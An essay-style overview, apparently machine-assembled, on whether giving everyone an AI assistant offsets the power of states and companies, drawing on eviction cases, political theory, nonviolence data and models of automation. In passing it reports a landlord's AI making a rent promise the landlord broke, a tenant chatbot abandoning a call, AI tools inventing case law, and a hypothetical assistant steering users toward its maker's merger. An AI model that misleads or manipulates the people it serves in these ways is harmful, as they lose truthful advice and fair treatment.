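# Civilian access to AI and the control of force, money and infrastructure

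## The argument about giving everyone an AI assistant

The debate over civilian access to AI is about whether ordinary people gain any protection against governments and large companies when each person can use a capable AI system. It grew out of a worry that obedient AI, which reliably does what its controller intends whether or not the aim is good, would serve a tyrant as well as anyone else. One reply is that every citizen could have a personal assistant, an AI system that advises and acts for one person and follows that person's instructions, and that together these assistants might balance the systems controlled by a few. The diffusion claim is that wide access to obedient AI offsets the power of governments and large companies. The resource objection is that power rests on force, money and infrastructure, which wide access to assistants does not redistribute.

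An eviction in Raleigh, North Carolina, in November 2026 illustrates the dispute. Laura Mack owed Colony Townhome Apartments $3,934.17. On 8 November she got an email, signed by the complex, asking when she could pay. She proposed 30 November and was told that date worked. Both emails came from Olivia, the landlord's AI assistant, according to Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home after apartment's AI assistant approves rent*. Eight days later she had an eviction notice, and she later moved to a hotel. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) presents the case as a simple broken promise and omits that a court had already ruled for the landlord on 23 October. The landlord says the emails concerned only the debt and could not change the court's order. Their legal effect is still unsettled, according to UKNIP's *Tenant says AI chatbot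 approved late rent before eviction*.

Only the landlord is known to have used AI in this case. Suppose Mack, the court and the officers who enforce its orders had all had access to it too. A good assistant would have read the October judgment, warned Mack that a friendly email about arrears might not suspend it, and helped her to appeal at once. But it would not have supplied the $3,934.17, and Mack says she had avoided earlier evictions by paying what she owed. It also could not have physically prevented a lockout.

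A London tenant did much better that autumn. David, whose surname the press withheld, faced a rent rise of £17.92 a month. He looked up similar flats on a property site, had an AI model draft his case under England's new Renters' Rights Act, and took it to a tribunal, which cut his rent by about $279 a month, to less than he had been paying. Wilkins (2026), who reports the case in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, calls him one of a small handful of successful challengers. Of 300 tribunal decisions that set a rent between May and November 2026, 237 raised it and only 20 put it below the existing level, according to Landlord Knowledge's *Hello Neighbour*. David's and Mack's cases differed more in the position of the state than in the quality of the advice. Mack was arguing against a judgment, whereas Parliament had given David a right and a tribunal that could bind his landlord.

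In autumn 2026, AI assistants could research case law, assemble evidence and draft a filing good enough to win, and agents such as Meta's Muse could also use websites for their owners. But assistants still invented cases. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* cites a database that lists 295 Australian proceedings in which a court or tribunal identified problematic use of AI.

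### What supporters of wide access claim

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, summarizes the case in Windows On Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026): "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He takes as his model the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap computers when many people on the left hated computers as large machines owned by the military and companies such as IBM. The hobbyists' movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak also cites the American system of checks and balances, which has lasted 250 years without depending on the virtue of presidents. He therefore rejects rule by a benevolent AI as firmly as rule by a government or a safety-minded company that controls AI.

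Barak acknowledges that the analogy with computers is imperfect, because computers shrank while AI systems have become bigger and more expensive. The few parties able to afford them might capture all the value they generate. He writes that concentration of power could be the "default path", but that people, institutions and legislators can choose otherwise. His position is broader than the diffusion claim because he wants a distribution of power built into how society develops and deploys AI, and public access is one part of that.

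Alex Komoroske, who heads the company Common Tools, argues in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that every person deserves a "Private Intelligence that works only for them". He worries about divided loyalty. A company that earns money from engagement and stores users' memories where they cannot fully inspect them has reasons to steer those users, first towards sponsored content and then towards whatever else suits the platform.

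Supporters often add that rival assistants would check one another. Alice's assistant serves Alice and Bob's serves Bob, so anyone who tries to do harm with one AI system runs into opposition from the others, much as a faction in a liberal democracy runs into opposition from other factions. This assumes that the opposing systems are strong enough to get in the way. If all they can do is write good letters of complaint, even a million of them would not be an obstacle unless somebody had to answer the letters.

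The word "offsets" is ambiguous here. It could mean that citizens become better off, because they earn more, pay less and get sound medical or legal advice free. It could mean that they become harder to cheat, because an assistant reads their contracts and spots unlawful fees. Or it could mean that they can stop a government or company that acts against them. That takes leverage, the ability to make a powerful actor change course by harming its interests or withholding something it needs.

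A person can easily have one of these without the others. A tenant who understands every clause of her lease is harder to cheat, but the landlord can still evict her. People can also be rich but powerless. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a future in which most people have no say in anything but live better than today's wealthiest, because those in charge happen to allow it. The diffusion claim answers the fear of tyranny only if it means that citizens can stop those who act against them, and the resource objection is to the claim in that sense.

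Rent appeals show how the first two benefits might grow into leverage. Loosemore (2026), *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, estimates that roughly 0.1 per cent of tenants use the right that David used. An application costs £47, a decision takes more than four months on average, and the tenant owes no increase in the meantime, so even a weak case usually saves the tenant money. Hassle holds people back, and Loosemore expects AI agents to remove it, leading to many more appeals at a cost that neither taxpayers nor landlords can sustain. He concludes that the policy is doomed in its current form, but the government would write its replacement.

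### The resource objection in four premises

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Political power rests in the last resort on armed force, money and infrastructure.
2. Cognitive assistance converts weakly into these for people who lack them.
3. Those who hold them get equal or better AI, and can use it to need fewer people.
4. The assistant runs on systems that they control.

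So wide access to assistants gives citizens little leverage.

If power rests on material resources and AI assistance does little to help citizens get them, citizens gain little even against a government with no AI. If the other side also has equal or better AI, it can cancel whatever citizens do gain, and if it controls the citizens' AI, it can take the gain away. Running a model on a home computer answers only the premise about control.

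Courts, elections and newspapers restrain governments every day without the use of weapons. The words "in the last resort" limit the premise to cases where a government defies these restraints. Theorists who trace power to the cooperation of the governed would dispute the premise even in those cases.

Cognitive assistance is help with knowing, planning, writing, coding, negotiating and persuading, but not the supply of money, goods or force. Conversion is turning that help into money, legal outcomes, organised groups or force. Individual cases show that conversion happens. Marcus, in The Independent, describes Lynn White of Long Beach, California, who lost her eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer, then overturned the result on appeal using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Two tenants in their seventies who could not afford lawyers also used AI to win an appeal against their housing association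 (Inside Housing, *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*). There is a lot of room for such gains, because Stanford (2026) estimates that about 75 per cent of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

Hindustan Times mentions two unpublished papers on American civil courts, both of which found large increases in filings by self-represented people using AI and no apparent change in their win rates, which stay low. This is good evidence that AI does little to improve a person's chances in any one case. But if filings rise and the win rate holds, the number of winners also rises, so many more people may be getting something out of the courts. An adviser writing for the University of Sussex attributes the remaining gap to judgment, because AI gives renters legal information, while a landlord's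 solicitor knows which arguments will hold and which claims to drop.

Landlords use AI too. At Park La Brea, a complex of more than 4,000 flats in Los Angeles, a chatbot called Liv takes tenants' messages and calls. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) includes an interview with a tenant, Brian Pace, who found that routine repairs had become faster. After he sent a photograph of a flooded hallway, a crew came within an hour. But when water came through his ceiling and he wanted to speak to a person, Liv promised to transfer him and the line went dead. Pace said he is now easier to ignore. His small example suggests why it matters to outsiders when an institution needs fewer people, since each clerk a machine replaces is one fewer person a tenant can persuade or embarrass. Landlords' greater resources do not guarantee that they use AI competently, however. The Civil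 Court of the City of New York (2025) fined a landlord's lawyer $1,000 for citing non-existent cases that came from an AI research tool, and the tenant substantially won.

80,000 Hours argues that an AI workforce would remove the need to convince many people that a very large project is good, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The same argument applies to a state that uses automated enforcement, which is surveillance, policing or armed force in which machines do work that officials, police or soldiers did. Access to AI may also be unequal from the start. Companies already use some models that they have not released, and under tiered access they give approved organisations stronger or less restricted models than the public gets.

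Most people reach an assistant through a provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented computers and sells or gives access to it. A provider can withdraw a model, as the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed. It may also act under state compulsion, meaning a legal order or official threat that makes it withdraw, alter, monitor or hand over something. The main exception is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without asking the developer's permission each time. Komoroske accepts that centralised models may be unavoidable because of cost, and would have people share the computers while keeping their own data private and portable. That would protect users' private data, but someone else could still shut off the model.

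Even if everyone had an AI assistant, the companies that make the assistants could use them to serve their own interests without switching them off. Hadshar imagines a dominant AI company that wants to merge with a rival in 2032. Most citizens have only limited consumer models, nearly all made by one of the two firms. When they ask their assistants about the merger, they get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest.

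### What holds now and what depends on automation

The premises about resources, conversion and control concern the present, so evidence from 2026 can count for or against them. The same is true of the remaining premise's claim about who has the better AI, but its claim that the powerful can do without people is mostly a forecast. Landlords have automated some front-desk work, but armies, police forces and tax offices still consist of people who can refuse, leak or strike.

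The most serious conclusions depend on that forecast. Governments now have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because citizens work, pay taxes and might rebel. If AI companies supplied most government revenue and machines did the fighting, then, as 80,000 Hours puts it, "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite". The timing is highly uncertain. The profile cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put the date for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated at 2116.

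The diffusion claim therefore faces two objections that need separate answers. The first is that an assistant today adds little to the leverage citizens already have from their work, votes and capacity to refuse. Even if that is right, citizens keep this older leverage, and an assistant may help them use it. The second is that automation would remove the older leverage and an assistant could not replace it. In the profile, Hadshar lists several reasons the danger might fade. Competition could keep giving consumers smarter models, perhaps no developer would gain a lasting lead, and voters and the press would resist if they could tell what was going on. Hadshar's proposed remedies include sharing the best AI widely whenever that is safe. Hadshar thus treats access as useful but doubts that it is enough.

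The profile's notes mention that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, though they could not have beaten the rest of the army. On the theory that Hadshar cites, a coup is a coordination game, which a small force wins by keeping everyone else from combining to stop it, and much depends on what the other soldiers believe about one another. This complicates a crude reading of the objection, because if armed force itself depends on belief and coordination, help with knowing and persuading may be more fundamental to power than a list of force, money and infrastructure suggests.

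## What political power rests on

The sociologist Max Weber made the classic case for the first premise in *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture in Munich. He argued that states have pursued too many different aims to be defined by them, but that all states use physical force. He therefore defined the modern state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within its territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows. For example, a landlord who wants to evict a tenant has to go to court and wait for its officers to act.

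Weber wrote that force is neither the normal nor the only means by which states govern. His definition of a state also requires that its claim to a monopoly on force succeed and that the force count as legitimate, and weapons alone cannot meet these conditions. A militia that holds a valley with plenty of rifles is not a state on this definition until people there accept its orders as binding. Weber also said that a ruler needs a staff to carry out orders, and that pay and honour help to keep the staff loyal. He therefore supports only a limited form of the premise: when law, habit and persuasion have all failed, the side that commands the army and police usually wins, but commanding them takes more than owning their weapons.

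The historical sociologist Michael Mann adds a source of power that the premise leaves out, which is ideology. In *The Sources of Social Power*, he defines power as the ability to make people do what they would not otherwise have done, and he identifies four sources of it. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things. Military power is the mobilisation of violence, which *Sources of power*, a short summary of Mann's definitions, calls the bluntest form. Political power is a state's regulation of a territory from its centre. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms, and it goes to whoever can meet that need, such as a church or a socialist party.

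Force and money in the premise correspond roughly to Mann's military and economic power, and infrastructure is partly economic and partly political. Nothing in the premise corresponds to ideological power. Mann argues that people need ideologies most, and are readiest to follow someone with a plausible theory, when the old institutions have stopped working and nobody has a tested alternative. Defenders of the premise might answer that ideas matter in ordinary times but armed force determines the outcome of a crisis, which is almost the reverse of Mann's view of ideas. He also denies that any single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society.

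*Power and Leadership (2018)*, a paper in complex systems science, derives Mann's four types from people's reasons for handing decisions to a leader. These reasons include wanting to belong to a group and wanting to avoid a threatened harm. On this account, even military power depends on the choices of the people it threatens. Some philosophers go further and argue that all government rests on those choices.

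### Power as cooperation

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume was puzzled by how easily a few people govern a great many, even though the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, and he applied this to military despotisms as much as to free governments.

Hume's argument is easiest to see with a tyrant who rules only by fear. The tyrant can personally hurt very few people, so to frighten a whole province he needs guards to use force for him. He may frighten the guards too, but each guard has reason to fear him only if he believes that the other guards will obey, and that belief is an opinion. Pay also depends on opinion, because nobody works for a promised reward unless he expects the ruler to be able to give it. Fear and self-interest can thus add to a ruler's authority once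 he has some, but Hume denies that they can create it.

Hume treats money in a similar way. He writes that a class may own a large share of a country's property for centuries without governing it if the constitution gives that class no part in power, because the public would see any attempt to take over as usurpation. If the constitution gives the class even a small part, as England's did through the House of Commons, it can gradually turn its wealth into power. Opinion can also restrain a ruler in some matters and leave him free in others. Hume observes elsewhere that a sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, whereas a French king could tax as he liked but would have endangered himself by attacking people's lives.

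Hume concedes that an emperor might drive his "harmless subjects, like brute beasts" against their will, as long as he leads his guards by their own opinion. His example is the sultan of Egypt with his mamluks, soldiers whom rulers bought abroad as slaves and trained apart from the population. So a government may need somebody's consent without needing the consent of the people it governs. On Hume's theory, citizens have little leverage if the ruler doesn't need their good opinion.

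Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, gave the cooperation view its sharpest modern form during the student revolts and the Vietnam War. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) complained that writers from left to right agreed with the American sociologist C. Wright Mills that violence is the ultimate kind of power. She argued that the two are different. Power is the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does, so a person "in power" is someone whom others have empowered to act in their name. Violence is a tool that multiplies the strength of whoever holds it. Unlike power, it can work up to a point without the support of many people.

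Arendt tested this on slavery. She argued that a master, though outnumbered by his slaves, kept control because other masters would come to his aid, and not by the whip alone. Her other example was May 1968 in France, when a student rebellion shook the state. President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and won the army's support with concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have needed to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

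Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, made this tradition practical. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he listed what a ruler needs: authority, people to serve him, their skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the means to punish those who disobey. A ruler can't supply these himself, so he gets them through institutions such as the civil service, the police, the courts, banks, firms, unions and churches, which Sharp's followers call pillars of support. On this view, a movement should work out which institutions a government depends on and persuade the people inside them to stop cooperating.

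This account fits infrastructure well. Arendt mentions a New York subway train whose doors failed in 1969. The passengers refused when officials asked them to get off, and the line shut down for four hours, delaying more than fifty thousand people. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes a February 2020 strike by hospital workers in Hong Kong, who owned neither the hospitals nor the border posts. They demanded the closure of the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three crossings.

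However, a worker can withdraw cooperation only if she can bear the consequences, and she usually needs others to join her. Arendt saw that a government can prevent this collective refusal through terror. She wrote that terror works to the degree that it isolates people from one another, and that informers keep them isolated because any neighbour could be a spy. She also thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been massacre and submission.

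### When soldiers refuse to fire

In Serbia in 2000, security forces disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević fell. A supporter of the first premise can easily explain this by saying that the people with guns always decide the outcome, and that the demonstrators won only because the security forces chose not to shoot.

Milošević had as many rifles after the refusal as before it, but the people in his chain of command were no longer willing to use them. An order to shoot passes from a president to a minister, a general and a colonel, and eventually a conscript has to fire at someone who may resemble his sister. Anyone in the chain can refuse, stall or pretend not to have understood. As in a coup, each man's choice depends partly on what he expects the others to do, and a soldier who refuses alone faces a court martial. Arendt describes a National Guardsman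 at Berkeley who threw down his weapon in front of the students and shouted that he could not stand it any more. The authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination. His refusal was as sincere as any in Belgrade, but too few of his comrades joined him.

Political power rests on organised cooperation as well as on control of force, money and infrastructure. An army depends on such cooperation, so weapons give a ruler power only while enough people obey him in using them. Bank accounts and power stations likewise depend on the cooperation of clerks and engineers. Arendt notes that governments have always had far better weapons than their people could assemble, yet revolutions have still succeeded. She writes that in Hungary in 1956, the arms changed hands within hours once obedience had collapsed.

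Weapons still matter. In 2011 the governments of Bahrain and Syria both used force against nonviolent movements. Bahrain's government crushed the movement, and Syria's started a civil war. Arendt admits that violence can always destroy power in a head-on clash, though she denies that it can create power. Ordinary citizens can hope to influence the decisions of those who hold the weapons before a clash comes. Their chances depend on how far those people share their opinions, know their families or need their goodwill.

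The premise would be better if it said that power rests on force, money and infrastructure, and on the obedience of the people who operate them. This strengthens the diffusion claim, because an AI assistant might help a civilian work out which officials are wavering or write an appeal that a conscript will believe. But a government can also use AI assistants to find the same officials.

Arendt allowed one exception to her theory. She wrote that even a ruler who relies on torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. They would remove the human factor and might let one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the essay, quotes a forecast that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That date was badly wrong, which is a reason for caution about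 similar forecasts, but drones and surveillance systems already do part of the work of soldiers and informers.

The exception makes automation central to the dispute. Hume's argument and the refusal in Serbia both depend on a ruler needing other people to act for him. With enough machines he would not need them, and the opinions of guards would no longer protect anyone. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* adds the condition that the robots must be perfectly obedient. Machines that sometimes refused orders to fire would leave some of the old restraint in place. A technical advance that made personal assistants more faithful to their owners could do the same for automated soldiers.

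Even partial automation can matter. Arendt observes that even a tyrant needs helpers, though perhaps not many. A robot army would still need programmers, mechanics and suppliers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. But a ruler can select, pay and watch five thousand technicians far more carefully than half a million soldiers, and the technicians might never have to see the people their machines were firing on. Formal models of why rulers make concessions describe this dependence on other people more precisely.

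### The record of unarmed campaigns

If governments depend on cooperation, unarmed movements should sometimes defeat armed states by withdrawing it. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested this on campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted only movements with "maximalist" aims, meaning those that sought to remove a national government, expel an occupier or secede, and left out protests about wages or policy. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent and recorded whether it had won. The sample had more than 200 violent campaigns and more than 100 nonviolent ones, according to the encyclopaedia article *Erica Chenoweth*.

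Chenoweth's later count covers 628 campaigns up to 2019, 325 of which relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. The table gives the share of campaigns that succeeded.

| Period | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

These results count against the view that the better-armed side simply wins. They also support Arendt's view that a violent contest favours the government, since 61 per cent of the armed campaigns failed outright, against 33 per cent of the unarmed ones. Chenoweth attributes the difference mainly to the larger size of unarmed movements. They can include old, cautious and respectable people, and so have more personal links to soldiers, officials and business owners who might change sides. In South Africa, for example, many white business owners publicly supported the movement against apartheid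 after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. The movements won by getting people who controlled force and money to stop supporting the government, which fits the amended premise better than the views of either Arendt or her opponents.

The coding has serious problems. About 40 per cent of the campaigns that Chenoweth counts as nonviolent had a violent flank, in which some participants fought the police or attacked opponents. A sceptic can therefore argue that nonviolence gets credit for victories that rioters helped win. Chenoweth replies that movements with violent flanks succeed less often. But movements that are already losing may be more likely to turn to violence, so the comparison does not show that violence made them fail.

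A campaign usually counts as a "success" if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak and caused the result. Chenoweth acknowledges that scholars contest this definition. Researchers have to judge what brought a government down, and a year is a short time. Chenoweth includes Hosni Mubarak's Egypt among the autocracies that succumbed to nonviolent movements, but the army was back in charge there by 2013. The definition is a much better measure of whether people could remove a ruler than of whether they held any power themselves afterward.

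Selection may matter more. A movement that the police break up early never becomes a mass campaign, so the data leave out failures where repression was most effective. People may also choose nonviolence where they already expect soldiers to hold back. Chenoweth and Stephan found that the advantage of nonviolence remained after they controlled for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity, but they could not measure everything that organisers know about their own country. The two-to-one ratio is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of choosing nonviolence, though many nonviolent campaigns did succeed.

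Success rates for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65 per cent in the 1990s, but fell in the last decade of the data. Chenoweth at first attributed the fall partly to governments learning to respond more cleverly (Waging Nonviolence, 2017). By 2020 Chenoweth gave more weight to changes in the movements. Their average peak size had dropped from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. They relied more on marches than on strikes, which do more economic damage, and more than half now had violent flanks. They also organised online, which brings out a crowd quickly but makes members easier to watch and does not build an organisation that can plan, negotiate and keep going.

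Chenoweth doubts that today's regimes are simply tougher, because observers tend to call a regime immovable until it falls and weak afterwards. That is a fair point about hindsight, but the strength of regimes and the weakness of movements are more closely connected than the essay allows. Governments plant agents in movements to provoke violence and use the movements' own online tools to find and arrest people, so cleverer governments may have caused some of the weaknesses that Chenoweth finds in the movements.

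### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that talk of superintelligence confuses capability with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as people who lived ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because of the tools and knowledge they have inherited. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same authors, adds that a gain in AI capability affects society only through a long chain of causes. The distinction between capability and power seems to favour the resource objection, since a tenant with a brilliant adviser may have gained capability but no power.

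Narayanan and Kapoor, however, use the distinction to reject the idea that advanced AI will make human labour superfluous, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI. If they are right, governments and companies will still need large numbers of people, and the most frightening part of the resource objection is much weaker. An objector who uses their distinction to play down the value of personal assistants also has to address that conclusion.

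The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on thinking. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he argues that human cognitive abilities, used with inherited culture and technology, give people collectively the power to transform the world. Intelligence helped humanity build Tokyo, but that doesn't settle who owns the buildings or who can order people out of them. Mann separates collective power, which people gain by working together, from distributive power, which some people exercise over others. Leverage is a kind of distributive power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) makes a related distinction between power to do things and power over people, and adds that AI increases the first kind most for those who are already privileged.

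Even so, unarmed people have repeatedly gained leverage by thinking and persuading. The Indian independence movement under Gandhi and Poland's Solidarity built their own institutions alongside those of the state. Chenoweth finds that movements draw larger and more varied support when they plan, train and form coalitions before going into the streets. Much of that work is cognitive, and argument was much of what persuaded soldiers to lower their rifles. The resource objection is too strong if it implies that help with such work is only a private convenience.

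How much an assistant would add depends on what movements have lacked. Online organising had already made it easy to reach people, yet unarmed campaigns won less often in the decade when they relied on it most. The weakness Chenoweth describes is closer to poor planning, so easier access to help with strategy might do more good than easier messaging did. That help would still have to produce groups whose members trust one another enough to strike when they could lose their jobs, or to stand in front of soldiers who have not decided what to do.

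## Why rulers have needed ordinary people, and how automation changes it

Workers who strike and soldiers who refuse to fire have leverage because someone in power needs them. Several models in economics and political science describe when that need makes a ruler concede, and they help show what an AI assistant could add.

### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to remain in power. It may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

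Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models the total cost as pg + Wz, where g is the quantity of public goods, p is their price, W is the size of the winning coalition (the supporters a leader needs to stay in power) and z is the private reward each member gets. A dictator can afford a villa for each of fifty officers. Villas for ten million voters would cost 200,000 times as much, so a leader who needs that many supporters is better off building hospitals. The theory therefore predicts better public policy where the coalition is large, regardless of whether the leader is kind.

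People outside the coalition matter mainly because they work and pay tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write a government's revenue as R + N × r × φ(g), where N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the supply of public goods, g. R stands for "free resources", such as oil income or foreign aid, which don't depend on what citizens produce. A leader who neglects schools and censors the press therefore cuts his own revenue, but he loses little of it if R is large.

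Some public goods, especially free speech and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt. A leader who fears a revolt can provide more of these goods to appease the public, or less of them to make organising harder. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments with plenty of free resources tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without such resources tended to provide more and democratise. A personal AI assistant resembles these public goods because it can make its owner both more productive and better organised. A leader who relies on taxes has a reason to tolerate better organised citizens because they are also more productive, but a leader who relies on free resources does not.

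The theory has had a mixed reception. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistics behind its best-known claim, that coalition size explains most of the effects of democracy, suffer from omitted variable bias. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in dictatorships without working rules for choosing a leader. These are serious problems for measuring coalitions, but less serious for the simpler point that free resources let a leader neglect more people.

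### Why a promise of money may not be enough

Rulers have sometimes given up political power as well as money. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent by 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it because it feared revolution and nobody would have believed a promise to share its wealth later.

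Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can always overthrow the elite, but a revolution destroys some or all of the country's capital. In quiet periods it would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Each period has probability q of being dangerous, and in a dangerous period enough capital would survive to make a revolution worthwhile. To prevent one, the elite can hand over money or the vote. The poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed, whereas the vote lets the majority set the tax rate in every later period, including the quiet ones.

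The algebra shows how much the doubt matters. Let T be the most that the elite can transfer to a poor person in one period, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. The elite's best promise is then worth less to a poor person than democracy by

β(1 − q)T / (1 − β).

The term 1 − q is the chance that a future period will be quiet and bring no payment. If q is 1, the threat of revolution never goes away, and the promise of payment is worth as much as the vote. If q is low enough, even the largest payment will not prevent a revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote.

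So the poor are more likely to get the vote when they are rarely dangerous than when they are always dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, introduced the welfare state. They issued a correction to the paper in 2018, but the reasoning about credibility does not depend on the exact cut-off for q.

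This is a possible problem for supporters of wide access. If assistants kept citizens permanently well organised, q would rise in the model, and the elite could keep power by making regular payments. Citizens could trust those payments to continue as long as they remained a threat. If automation later removed the threat, the payments would stop, and citizens would have no vote they could use to restore them.

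The model leaves out much of what an AI assistant might do, because it omits two problems where help with organising and persuading would matter most. It treats the poor as a single player, which sets aside the problem that each of them may stay at home because he expects the others to. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that it also gives the elite no way to buy off some of the poor, a common way to break up a movement.

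The historical evidence mostly supports the link between the threat of revolt and the extension of the vote. Aidt's *Workers of the world, unite!* tests this link in European countries between 1820 and 1938. It uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could alarm rulers but were not caused by domestic politics. The results fit the theory, though wars also seem to have prompted some reforms. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, finds the same pattern in Africa and in Britain's 1832 reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. Fear of revolt is therefore an important reason why rulers shared power, but probably never the only one.

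### What changes when machines do the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if rulers and companies stopped needing people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and without trying because the systems cannot run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, but that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent.

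Earlier machines did narrow tasks, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI might compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs they would otherwise move to. It could replace workers without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators may fall behind its rivals.

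Both kinds of influence then weaken. Employers can do without strikers, and consumers who have lost their wages have less spending to withhold. A government that taxes AI profits has less to lose from ignoring its voters. Even if voters respond by electing a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the leverage to the state, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

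Finally, a loss of influence in one place makes losses elsewhere more likely. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, which makes them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes at all, even if every AI system followed its instructions. A large supply of obedient AI assistants would not by itself prevent this, because the problem is what firms and governments have reason to ask AI to do.

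Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a narrower argument about the selfish reasons companies and states have to look after people. Silicon Valley companies have done their employees' laundry because good programmers could leave for a competitor. If AI can do the programming, companies have no reason to offer such perks, and the state has less reason to educate programmers.

*The Intelligence Curse* accepts the common reply that people will always want human teachers, but argues that this leaves open who would pay for the school. Parents without wages could not, and a government that paid would gain no future taxpayers. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The more a rich country relied on AI companies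 for revenue, as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, the less its government would need its people.

*The Intelligence Curse*, which draws on work by MacInnes and colleagues, also uses ancient warfare to show that technology has changed rulers' needs before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and according to the paper, power then became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. On this account, giving everyone an AI system would resemble the spread of iron only if rulers needed the people who held it. A king whose army needed no soldiers would have no need for people with iron swords, although they might still use the swords against him.

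Both arguments depend on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while people did half the work, rulers would still need them.

### A general strike, with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country's output is 100, and its ruler takes 30 per cent. Ordinary people produce a share h of the output, and machines produce the rest. The people demand a concession that would cost the ruler 15. If he refuses, they call a general strike. A successful strike stops everything they produce. The chance of success is 0.4 without AI assistants and 0.8 with them, because the assistants help the strikers plan and coordinate.

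The ruler's expected loss from refusing is 30 × h × the chance that the strike succeeds. He concedes if this is more than 15.

| People's share of output (h) | Expected loss without assistants | Expected loss with assistants | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 | Refuses without assistants, concedes with them |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | Refuses in both cases |

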